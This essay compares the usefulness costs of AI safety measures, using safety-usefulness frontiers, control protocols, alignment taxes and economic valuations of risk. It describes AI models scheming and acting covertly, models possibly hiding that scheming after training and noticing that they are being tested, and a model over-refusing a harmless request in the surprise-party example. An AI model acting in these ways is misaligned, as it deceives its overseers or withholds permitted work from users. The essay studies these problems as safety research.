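# Measuring what AI safety costs in usefulness, and whether control and alignment can be compared on that basis

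## Safety, usefulness and the frontier between them

AI developers can make harm from their systems less likely in many ways, but most of these have drawbacks. A safeguard can slow a system down, add to its computing bill, or make the model (the trained program at the system's core) worse at the work people want from it. Researchers measure these losses because developers will tolerate only so much. If two safeguards give the same protection and one causes half the loss, that one is the better choice, and a company in a hurry is also more likely to install it.

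Comparing safeguards this way is fairly simple when they are similar. It is harder across the two broad families of AI safety work: methods that change the model, and methods that put safeguards around it on the assumption that it may be hostile.

### Changing the model and guarding against it

An alignment measure is a change to a model's training or data that is meant to give the model itself the right goals or behaviour. The most common one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they rate highly. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a more specialised one, in which the company taught two models to read and reason about a short list of rules before acting. The rules forbid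 covert action, and in doubtful cases the model has to assume that an action breaks them. Such a rule could make a model less useful. Suppose someone asks an office assistant built on the model to book a room for a colleague's surprise party and keep it off the shared calendar. The request is harmless, but it involves hiding something from the colleague, so the model refuses and the person has to book the room by hand.

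A control protocol is a set of safeguards around a model that should prevent serious harm even if the model is trying to cause it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea from computer security in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach. They treat the AI system as an untrusted insider, something like an employee who has a working badge but whom nobody can vouch for, so they propose monitoring it and limiting its access. These safeguards tend to make the system less useful by adding delay. If a firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers but has a clerk approve each payment, the agent might finish its batch at midnight, but the money won't leave until ten the next morning, after an hour of the clerk's time. The approval step makes the work slower and more expensive without making the agent any less capable.

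The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists losses of both sorts. "Unlearning", further training that removes a model's knowledge of a dangerous field, makes the model safer but less helpful to people with good reasons to ask about that field. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs need extra computing. Human approval is often impractical where decisions are made quickly, as in a chat application with millions of users.

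A developer can use both alignment and control. Shah and colleagues want to train an aligned model as the first line of defence and use a second to limit the damage if that training has failed. But a developer who spends staff time and computing power on one has less left for the other, which is why people want to compare them.

Publications differ in what they mean by "control" and "alignment". Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, define control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed so that it behaves as desired, and they warn that other authors' definitions are not equivalent to theirs. Under their definition, an ordinary filter for abusive text counts as control. Shah and colleagues use "AI control" more narrowly, to mean limiting harm from a model that is already misaligned. This leads to a stricter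 test, because a safeguard passes only if it holds against a model that works against it. Casper and Mindermann use "alignment" for something developers do to a model, while the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as a property of the model, its tendency to use its abilities as people intend. A developer can therefore do alignment work on a model without making it aligned in the glossary's sense.

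### Scheming

The hostile model that control researchers have in mind is usually a scheming one, which secretly pursues goals its developers would reject while appearing to cooperate. OpenAI compares scheming to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and hides it well enough to look as law-abiding as an honest trader, and more successful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, used the word more narrowly in *Scheming AIs* (2023), for AIs that play along with their training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. OpenAI's definition doesn't require that motive and includes any secret agenda.

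Scheming also makes alignment measures hard to score. To test the rule-based training described above, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, used the rate of covert actions as a stand-in for scheming. A model acts covertly when it deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to the task. After the training, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for its o4-mini, in tests covering more than 180 environments that differed from the ones in training.

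But a model that had only learned to hide its scheming better would produce the same drop. The two companies also found that the trained models more often recognised that they were being tested, which by itself reduces covert behaviour. The 0.4% is therefore good evidence of what o3 did in those tests but much weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. On conversations that resembled ordinary use of ChatGPT, the training cut deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%, though OpenAI measured this differently, so the two results are not directly comparable. A control protocol is attractive partly because it can be used without first settling whether training removed the scheming or hid it.

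### Two scales and a starting point

To compare a safety measure's cost with its benefit, researchers need scales for safety and usefulness. Safety is how unlikely a stated harm is with the measure in place. Usefulness is how much of the wanted work the system still does with the measure in place, in a stated unit such as tasks finished per day. The cost of the measure is the usefulness lost relative to a reference model, which is the model without the measure. For a system that finishes 90 tasks a day with the measure in place, the cost is 10 tasks a day if the reference model finishes 100, and zero if it also finishes 90.

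So does the exact definition of each scale. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, an essay from a non-profit that works on AI control, offers three ways to define them, and they are quite far apart:

- Safety is the chance that the developer's own AI causes no catastrophe through misaligned actions, and usefulness is the chance that other people cause none. (The thought is that holding back a useful AI has dangers of its own.)
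- Usefulness is speed: how fast the developer progresses towards its goals, compared with how fast it would go if it ignored the risk from its own AI. A safeguard might then cost, say, a 20% slowdown.
- Safety is how well things go if the model is scheming, and usefulness is how well they go if it is not. Control researchers have used this pair.

Redwood Research says the choice makes little difference to its own argument, which concerns a single reasonable developer whose preferences can be described in any of these terms. But it matters a great deal to anyone comparing two studies by different teams. If one study's safety figure assumes a scheming model and the other's doesn't, the two figures measure different things, even if both are 85%.

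### Six options on one chart

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses an AI system for office work and worries about one harm, the system leaking customer records. Usefulness is the number of tasks the system finishes for every 100 that the reference model finishes. Safety is the percent chance that a year goes by without a leak. The company can run the reference model with no safety measure or choose one of five.

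| Option | Usefulness (%) | Safety (%) | Which options dominate it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No measure | 100 | 50 | none |
| A | 97 | 70 | none |
| B | 95 | 65 | A |
| C | 90 | 85 | none |
| D | 80 | 88 | none |
| E | 70 | 80 | C and D |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on both scales and better on at least one. A dominates B because it leaves the system more useful (97 against 95) and safer (70 against 65). C and D both dominate E; C, for example, is more useful (90 against 70) and safer (85 against 80). A company that cares only about these two scales has no reason to choose B or E. The other four options make up the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates.

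B looks reasonable on its own. It gains 15 points of safety for 5 points of usefulness, or 3 for each point given up, and a team that tested it only against the reference model could honestly report a good result. B is a poor choice only because A is better. This is a reason to be wary of studies that compare a single safety measure with no measure at all.

Each successive step along the frontier gains less safety per point of usefulness lost. Going from no measure to A gains 20 points of safety and loses 3 of usefulness, a ratio of about 6.7. Going from A to C gains 15 and loses 7, a ratio of about 2.1, and going from C to D gains 3 and loses 10, a ratio of 0.3.

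Suppose the company is using A and wants 85% safety. It can switch to C and accept the larger loss of usefulness, which moves it along the frontier. Or someone could invent a new measure, F, with a usefulness of 95 and a safety of 85. F dominates C because it is just as safe and more useful, and it also dominates B and E. The frontier would then run from no measure through A and F to D, so part of it would have moved outward.

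Redwood Research describes two basic ways to get more safety from a developer: improve the technology, or raise the safety budget, which is how much usefulness the developer is willing or able to give up. In the example, a company with a budget of 5 points could reach 70% safety before F was available and can reach 85% with it, without caring more about safety. Without F, it would have had to double its budget to reach 85%.

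### What the frontier leaves open

Once the frontier has ruled out the bad options, choosing among the rest requires an exchange rate, meaning how much usefulness the decision-maker would give up for one unit of safety. Where this rate should come from is disputed. Companies with different rates can choose different options even if they agree on every number in the table. Among the six original options, moving from no measure to A gives up 0.15 points of usefulness for each point of safety gained, moving from A to C gives up about 0.47, and moving from C to D gives up about 3.3. A company willing to give up a quarter of a point would stop at A, one willing to give up a full point would go on to C, and only one willing to give up more than 3.3 would choose D.

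Switching the system off is also on the frontier, because no other option can dominate it. It scores 0 for usefulness and 100 for safety, since a system that is off leaks nothing. This option is more than a technicality, as Redwood Research counts refraining from training or deploying a model among the measures that use the most of a safety budget.

An option can also be on the frontier even though nobody who trades safety against usefulness at a fixed rate would pick it. Once F is available, moving from no measure to A gains about 6.7 points of safety per point of usefulness lost, and moving from A to F gains 7.5. Any such company that finds the first move worthwhile will therefore want to make the second as well, so it won't stop at A, although no other option dominates A.

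This arithmetic works because every option in the invented example is scored on the same tasks, the same harm and the same reference model, so the table does not need to separate alignment measures from control protocols. Real measurements are harder to compare. If A is a training method, its 3 lost points may be tasks that the model now refuses, and its 70% may depend on how the model behaves when researchers test it. If C is a control protocol, its 10 lost points may be work still waiting for a clerk at the end of the day, and its 85% may describe how well the safeguards hold against a model that is trying to leak the records. These differences raise the question of whether researchers can place control protocols and alignment measures on one such chart.

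## The view that one frontier can rank every safety measure

The case for putting control protocols and alignment measures on one chart is that a developer will accept only so much delay and expense, and both count toward that limit. The developer has no reason to care which kind of measure it uses, only how much safety it gains for each unit of usefulness it gives up. Buck Shlegeris made this argument in June 2026, in a Redwood Research essay on what he calls the safety–usefulness tradeoff model.

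Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer will accept a slowdown of at most 10% and has four measures to choose from.

| Measure | Cut in the risk of catastrophe (points) | Slowdown (%) | Points gained per 1% of slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human approval of risky actions | 4 | 10 | 0.4 |
| Extra alignment training | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Automatic monitoring | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Filtering the training data | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

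If the developer starts with the measure that cuts risk the most, it chooses human approval, which uses the whole 10% budget and cuts risk by 4 points. If it starts with the best ratio, it chooses monitoring, then training and filtering, which together use the same 10% and cut risk by 6 points. This better package combines a control protocol with two alignment measures, and the developer could choose it without classifying the measures as control or alignment.

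The example simplifies real life by assuming that cuts in risk add up. In practice, monitoring has less to catch if the alignment training has worked, so the two together might gain 4 points instead of 5. Because the value of each measure depends on what else is in place, the developer has to score whole packages. This takes more work, but each package still has a safety figure and a loss of usefulness, so it can go on the chart.

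Better technique can produce the same gain as a larger budget. If someone built tools that cut the slowdown from human approval to 2%, the developer could combine approval with monitoring and training and gain 9 points within its old budget. With the original tools, the developer would have to accept an 18% slowdown for the same gain.

### Two developers who would trade efficiently

A ranking like this is only useful if developers act on it. Shlegeris describes two settings in which they might.

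He calls one the "rushed reasonable developer". This developer agrees with the person advising it about both the dangers and what matters, but it can't take its time. It might, for instance, have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous if that competitor caught up. It wants safety for its own sake, and any month it wastes on a poor safeguard could have gone to a better one or to staying ahead. It therefore looks for the best ratio of safety to lost usefulness without anyone pushing it, and if a researcher finds a way to get the same protection with less loss of usefulness, it will switch.

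Shlegeris thinks imagining this developer helped his work on control, since staff at AI companies often complain that safety researchers suggest impractical things. He also worries that the habit has biased him towards asking what people can do with weak influence, and away from asking how to make major changes to what developers do.

In the other setting, "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risks than the person pushing for safety does. The developer may think misalignment is unlikely, or it may care more about profits or a lead over another country. For this setting, Shlegeris redefines usefulness as whatever the developer's decisions aim at, and safety as how good the outcome is by the standards of the person pushing for safety. These goals overlap somewhat, since neither side wants an AI takeover.

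Trades can still be efficient in this setting if the two sides negotiate directly. Suppose a group of engineers whom the company badly wants to keep threatens to quit. The company will make concessions up to some total cost before it would rather let them go. It doesn't mind which concessions make up that total, so the engineers will choose the measures they think add the most safety. Working there also helps them ask for sensible measures and check that the company has carried them out. The company will accept a higher cost if other valuable employees join them. A developer that shares the engineers' values but thinks the risk is small may also accept a higher cost if they show it evidence that the risk is larger.

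The argument works because the people who choose the safety measures are also the ones who want safety. Shlegeris does not extend it to cases where the pressure comes from regulators or the public, who have their own beliefs.

The budget could be very small. In an earlier essay, *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris imagined a company where ten employees take misalignment seriously and the leadership doesn't. He assumed that the group would have about 3% of the company's computing power, and that the company would remove any safeguard that made other people's work harder. Some readers thought even this was generous. One suggested starting from 1%, roughly the group's share of the staff, and lowering that to perhaps 0.3%, and added that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work. For a group in that position, how much computing power a measure needs and how much it hinders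 others largely determine whether it happens at all. This is probably the best practical reason to measure both carefully.

### What each pair of definitions counts

Shlegeris's three pairs of definitions count different things, and each gets its exchange rate from a different place.

The exchange rate between safety and usefulness is easiest to find when both measure the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. Safety is then the chance of avoiding one caused by misaligned actions of the developer's own AI, and usefulness is the chance of avoiding one caused by other people. Shlegeris calls these risks "action risk" and "inaction risk". A developer that holds back lowers the first but may raise the second, for example by letting a careless competitor take the lead. If the two kinds of catastrophe are equally bad and independent of each other, the chance of avoiding both is safety multiplied by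 usefulness. With safety at 80% and usefulness at 90%, that chance is 72%, and one more point of safety offsets a loss of about 1.1 points of usefulness. When both risks are small, the rate is very close to one for one.

These definitions leave out everything short of catastrophe, including profits, new medicines and ordinary accidents. They also classify some harms unexpectedly. If a terrorist used the developer's own AI to build a weapon, the definitions, taken literally, would count the attack as a loss of usefulness, because a person caused it.

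Shlegeris thinks evidence about the risks is valuable in itself, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a slowdown would cut action risk by 4 points if the model is scheming and by nothing if it isn't, and would add 1 point of inaction risk either way. If the chance of scheming is 25%, the slowdown cuts action risk by 1 point on average, which only offsets the inaction risk it adds. With a test that reveals whether the model is scheming, the developer can slow down only when it is. That reduces total risk by 3 points a quarter of the time, or 0.75 points on average. The slowdown still adds 1 point of inaction risk whenever it is used, but the developer now uses it only when it does more good than harm.

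If usefulness is measured as speed, which Shlegeris calls "effective serial speed", a 20% slowdown applies to all the developer's resources, including computing and labour. This is convenient because one figure covers staff time, computing and waiting.

This scale leaves out why the developer wants speed. At 80% of full speed, a 12-month project takes 15 months. If the nearest competitor is a year behind and works at full speed, the developer still finishes nine months ahead. If the competitor is two months behind, the developer finishes a month after it. The developer loses 20% of its speed in both cases, but in the second it may also have lost its whole reason for hurrying. Shlegeris accepts that a developer using this scale also needs a full account of how its speed affects the risk, and the exchange rate would come from that account.

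In the pair that control researchers have used, safety is the expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are) if the model is scheming, and usefulness is the expected utility if it is not. Here the exchange rate depends on the chance of scheming. If that chance is *p*, the overall expected utility is

*p* × safety + (1 − *p*) × usefulness,

so one unit of safety is worth *p*/(1 − *p*) units of usefulness. At a 50% chance of scheming the rate is one for one. At 10% a unit of safety is worth only about 0.11 units of usefulness, and at 1% about 0.01. Two developers who agree on every test result could therefore choose very different safeguards because they disagree about how likely scheming is.

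In practice Shlegeris simplifies further and takes safety to depend only on the chance of a catastrophe if the model is scheming. That is reasonable if the danger of catastrophe outweighs any good a scheming model might do. Honest mistakes by a model that isn't scheming don't affect this safety figure and can only lower usefulness. Neither figure includes the chance of scheming, so an alignment measure that only makes scheming less likely would leave both unchanged.

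### How progress in AI could enlarge the budget

Shlegeris also argues that research which makes AI more capable can lead a reasonable developer to give up more for safety, because extra speed has diminishing returns. Extending a lead over a competitor from one month to three might matter enormously to a developer, while extending it from 13 months to 15 would matter much less. Anything that makes the developer more powerful should therefore make it willing to give up more speed for safety.

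Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) find a similar effect for whole societies in *Existential Risk and Growth*, which models a planner who decides how much possible consumption to give up for safety. In their main example, better technology makes more consumption possible but also raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe, unless the planner gives up more. A poor society accepts new risks because it badly needs the extra consumption. As it gets richer, it gains less from consuming a little more and has a more valuable future to lose, so it gives up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk can therefore rise at first and later fall, if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

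Unlike their planner, a company has competitors. Shlegeris warns that the effect is weaker in practice than it first looks, because advances spread between AI companies through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking. If a discovery soon makes competitors faster too, the developer is no further ahead than before and has no more time to spend on safety. The argument therefore supports capability research mainly where a careful developer can keep the results to itself.

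### When a larger budget would do harm

If both scales are risks of catastrophe, a reasonable developer that followed the advice to enlarge its safety budget would increase the total risk. It already adopts every measure that lowers action risk by more than it raises inaction risk, so the only measures left to add would do more harm than good. Suppose it has rejected another round of testing because the testing would cut action risk by 1 point but add 2 points of inaction risk through delay. If a larger budget led it to run the testing after all, total risk would rise by 1 point.

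On this view, better techniques are still worth having, but the budget should stay the same. The view also makes it hard to explain why anyone should campaign for safety in particular, because a person who cares equally about both kinds of catastrophe has just as much reason to campaign for usefulness.

The best answer is that real developers are not this reasonable. They also want revenue and prestige, which push them to take too much action risk. Suppose a company has rejected testing that would cut action risk by 3 points and add only 1 point of inaction risk, because the testing would delay a product. A larger budget would now lower total risk by 2 points. More generally, if such a company cared slightly more about the total risk of catastrophe, most of the improvement would come from lower action risk, and inaction risk might even rise a little. Someone can therefore have good reason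 to campaign for safety without valuing it more than usefulness.

This answer depends on a judgement about how developers behave, and their behaviour could change. A company might be so nervous about handing work over to AI systems that it keeps people in charge of tasks that AI would do better, while a more dangerous competitor catches up. Someone worried about the total risk should then push the company to accept more action risk. Shlegeris does not expect this in the near future. He thinks AI companies will impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, but he offers no measurement to support this forecast. He also says that since writing *Ten people on the inside* he has become keener on pushing companies to give up more usefulness.

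In his two settings, I take the result to mean that pressing a developer for a larger budget makes sense when political will is limited, but not when the developer already weighs the risks correctly.

A change in circumstances could still justify a larger budget for that developer. With a longer lead, for example, the extra testing might no longer add 2 points of inaction risk, and the developer would then choose to do the testing unprompted.

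### A price from economics

This leaves open what the exchange rate between safety and usefulness should be when usefulness is measured in money. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) tried to work out an answer for society as a whole. He used the value that US agencies place on an average American life in ordinary safety policy, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per head (about $85,000).

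In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction, which strikes once, at the end of a period of perhaps ten years. The person should keep spending until the last dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety it could buy. Jones rearranges that condition into

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life,

where *s* is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is in years of consumption: $10 million divided by $56,000, the average American's yearly consumption, is about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, both of which Jones regards as cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

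Jones's fuller calculation assumes that each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. Jones finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of the runs, the best choice was to spend at least 1%, which Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year for the United States. In a third of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or the spending did too little to reduce it.

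In the baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and removes a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth only about $33,000 at the model's starting value of $10 million a life. The mismatch arises because the model counts ten years of spending towards reducing the risk but only one year of lost consumption as the cost. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar in the baseline case returns about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best choice would be to spend nothing. The same correction lowers the best level of spending in every simulation that favoured some spending, and it turns the rough 1.8% of GDP a year into about 1.8% of a single year's GDP, spread over the decade. If the value of survival triples, as it does in a variant where Jones counts one future generation, the first dollar returns about $1.27 and some spending becomes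 worthwhile again.

The price of $10 million a life doesn't depend on that calculation, and it matters most for ranking safety measures. At that price, for 340 million Americans, a safeguard costing $10 billion is worth having if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 340,000. That would justify a far larger safety budget than the one Shlegeris imagines for his ten employees, as long as the safeguard really lowers the risk by that much.

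Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find a high price, using a different method. They ask what share of consumption people should give up every year, forever, to get the benefits of advanced AI with no existential risk. Even with the risk set at 1%, to match the low estimates of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, their answer is at least 10%. This is the price of removing the risk entirely, which no available safety measure does, so it is better read as an upper limit than as a recommended level of spending.

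Actual government spending suggests a much lower price per life. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) examines US spending on defence against asteroids, which could also wipe out a population. It estimates that about $3 billion lowered the chance of such a disaster in the United States by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. This is roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark for the same horizon. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier leaves both explanations open and still agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly against AI risk. But a tenfold difference in the exchange rate could easily change which point on the frontier someone chooses.

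Jones treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI development. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, doubts that the two can be separated so neatly, since most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect development. A safeguard that costs little money but slows a developer by 20% would look like a small sacrifice by Jones's measure but a large one by Shlegeris's.

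A company could not set its safety budget from a price that was correct for society, because it bears the cost of its safeguards while everyone shares the protection. Jones, in his interview with Gilson, compares the race between AI labs to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A lab may expect that if it slowed down alone, the others would carry on and the danger would arrive anyway, so it keeps racing. Its safety budget then stays below what society would choose, even if everyone who works there accepts Jones's price.

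## The view that the cost to watch is the alignment tax

A lab that expects its competitors to carry on regardless will accept only safety measures that put it at little disadvantage. An older way of measuring the cost of safety starts from this limit and compares an aligned model with an otherwise similar unaligned one. The extra cost of the aligned model is called the alignment tax, or safety tax, and the question is whether it is small enough for developers to accept.

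The alignment tax includes developers' time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the writing on AI alignment has appeared, describes two extremes in its entry on the term. With "No Tax", aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. With "Max Tax", aligning the system destroys all its performance, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and no system at all.

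A frontier shows both safety and usefulness, but the alignment tax is a single figure for lost usefulness, because it is calculated on the assumption that the aligned model really is aligned. That assumption is fine for a safety method whose effect is well established. For any other method, a low tax could mean that the method did very little, since a training method that left a model unchanged would also have almost no tax.

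### From development time to test scores

The early argument was about time. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of advanced AI, compared two imaginary projects in *Aligning adds time*, a page now on the Alignment Forum. Both have the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner to build a superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky thought the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. It would therefore need at least three years if the reckless project took two, and at least eight if the reckless project took six.

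The evidence was analogies with other fields. NASA has produced almost bug-free code at 100 times the usual cost per line, and surgeons take longer operating on people than they would on plants if killing 10% of the plants were acceptable. Engineers who don't know which part will fail have to strengthen every part. These analogies make some delay plausible, but they can't show how long it would be.

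In a 2020 talk, alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the tax, according to the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism community. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making AI methods easier to align or by speeding up work on methods that are already easier to align. Shlegeris describes much the same choice, between a larger safety budget and better technology.

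By 2021 researchers were measuring the alignment tax on real models. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tested a very light intervention, which was to place 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each request. They compared the models' scores with and without these conversations. On two sets of programming problems, the conversations lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the two largest. On Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, they lowered scores slightly, but changing the format of the questions had a much larger effect. Askell and colleagues also warned that heavier alignment measures might impose a larger tax.

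### What InstructGPT lost and got back

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a more intensive method, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests and ranked answers that the model had produced. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then used its predictions as the reward when training GPT-3 further.

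This training made the model worse at several standard tests. The table shows scores out of 100 for the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when each question came with worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After feedback training | With pretraining data mixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
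| Questions that need reasoning over a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the results when the researchers also kept training the model, during the feedback training, to predict ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data. This removed most of the tax, and the model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag. A stronger penalty for drifting away from the starting model would have been a simpler remedy, but in tests on a small version, even a penalty 100 times the default did not restore the lost scores.

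The remedy worked better when the questions came with worked examples, recovering 5.6 of the 7.5 points lost on DROP. Without examples, the feedback training cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 13.1, and the remedy raised it only to 15.2.

The remedy recovered lost performance through extra training. It used eight pretraining examples for every episode of feedback training, which doubled the training time. A ratio of 32 seemed to give better answers in early experiments but made training take several times as long, so the researchers settled on eight. Even with the extra training, the final run used 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), about 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3 itself.

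Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low alignment tax because developers might not adopt a technique with a high one, and they called their results good news for human feedback in this respect. But they measured the tax for a fairly undemanding kind of alignment. They prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when that could lead to harm. The scores therefore leave out most of the usefulness the model would lose if it were trained to refuse dangerous requests.

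These figures come from models much weaker than those in use in 2026, and more recent experiments have measured the alignment tax on newer models.

### Three taxes and three kinds of competitiveness

Test scores measure only part of the alignment tax. Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT project, divides the tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with its unaligned version. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, computing and pay for human raters. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a freshly pretrained model into one aligned enough to release.

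Leike roughly guesses that the development tax for InstructGPT was between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 cost to develop. Computing for the final training run came to only 1.6%, but his estimate also includes building the software, managing the raters and doing the research. The time to deployment was about nine months for GPT-3. Leike says it later fell to less than three months for a pretty good model, because the team could reuse data and code.

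Two years before InstructGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo had drawn a similar but not identical set of distinctions. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked how well an AI system compares with its competitors in performance, cost and the date when it is ready.

| What the developer loses | Leike's name for it | Kokotajlo's name for the weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The system does worse work | Performance tax | Less performance-competitive |
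| The system costs more to build | Development tax | Less cost-competitive |
| The system needs more computing for work of the same quality | Performance tax | Less cost-competitive |
| The system is ready later | Time-to-deployment tax | Less date-competitive |

Kokotajlo combines the costs of building and running a system, while Leike separates them. Leike also compares a model with its own unaligned version, whereas Kokotajlo compares it with competitors' systems. A developer whose unaligned model is 30% better than anyone else's could lose 10% of its performance to alignment and still have the best product.

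Which loss matters most depends on the kind of race. Kokotajlo imagines a world in which the first AI to reach a certain level improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. In that world, a project that finishes 100 days late loses even if its system is twice as capable and half the price. If AI instead takes over the economy gradually across several decades, the finishing date hardly matters, and the designs with the best mix of performance and cost win. If a few powerful factions compete through strategy and propaganda, each needs the most capable AI advisers it can get, and their price matters much less.

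Kokotajlo offers these worlds as illustrations, not forecasts, but they are a good reason not to add up the three taxes too soon. A safety measure whose only tax is a 100-day delay would be ruinous in the first world and almost harmless in the second.

### Turning lost performance into computing

A 13-point drop on a translation test is hard to compare with a cost in money, so Leike proposes measuring a performance tax in extra computing. If matching the unaligned model's performance takes *T*% more computing when the aligned model answers requests, the tax is *T*%.

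One way to use the extra computing is best-of-*n* sampling, in which the system produces *n* answers to the same request and keeps the best. Suppose an unaligned model handles 100 tasks with one answer each. If the aligned model needs best-of-2 on every task to do as well, it produces 200 answers, which Leike counts as a 100% tax.

Leike's other example is an aligned model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. He multiplies 4 by 10% and gets a tax of 40%. But this counts all four answers as extra, although the unaligned model would have produced one anyway. Out of 100 tasks, 90 need one answer and 10 need four, for a total of 130 answers. If we count only the extra answers, as in the best-of-2 example, the tax is 30%.

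The unit is useful because computing has a price. If a company spends $1 million a month on running its model, a 30% tax adds $300,000. But expressing lost performance as extra computing assumes that more attempts can make up the loss, and it leaves out the cost of choosing the best answer. More attempts may not help if a model has learned to refuse a harmless request, because it may refuse every time.

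### When 10% is too much and 1,000% is not

Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. If several companies have equally capable models and alignment makes one of them 10% more expensive, customers can leave for the others. Businesses that use a model through an API can switch especially easily, by redirecting their requests to another company's model.

Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The safeguards made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes, and the competitors became more popular. As Leike acknowledges, the products also differed in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the tax. The argument also assumes that nobody enforces common standards. If every company faced the same 10% tax, none would lose customers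 to a competitor that avoided it, which is the reason for the coordination Christiano had in mind.

Leike expects a much higher tax to be tolerable when developers use AI to do alignment research. An AI doing this research doesn't have to compete with unaligned AIs for customers, and its work may be a small part of a much larger project. Suppose a new AI system costs $1 billion to develop, and the alignment research for it would cost 1% of that, or $10 million, if an untaxed AI did the work. A tax of 1,000% adds $100 million, which brings the research to $110 million, or 11% of the development cost. The same tax would make a commercial product eleven times as expensive to run as an unaligned competitor.

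This sum assumes that each generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work, and that the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next, because otherwise the increases compound. Leike also considers the possibility that a fixed amount of research finds a solution that works for all later systems. Then the only thing that matters is whether people can raise enough money for the research, tax included, before it is too late. If the research would cost $1 billion without the tax and $11 billion with it, and $50 billion is available, the tax makes no difference to whether the research succeeds.

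Delay is still a problem in both cases. If alignment research can't keep up with progress in AI, developers would have to slow down or pause, which Leike thinks would be very hard to coordinate. A 1,000% tax is therefore much easier to accept if the extra computing can run in parallel. If each step has to wait for the one before, a month of work could take eleven months.

Leike's example is no longer hypothetical. In 2026 Anthropic tested AI agents as automated alignment researchers, tasked with reducing common failures such as deception. In *Alignment is not solved*, also from 2026, Leike describes the goal as a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust to do it well more than they trust themselves. The high tax is supposed to provide that trust, so paying eleven times the price for an AI researcher makes sense only if there is good evidence that it is more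 trustworthy than the cheap one.

### Negative taxes and the choice of reference model

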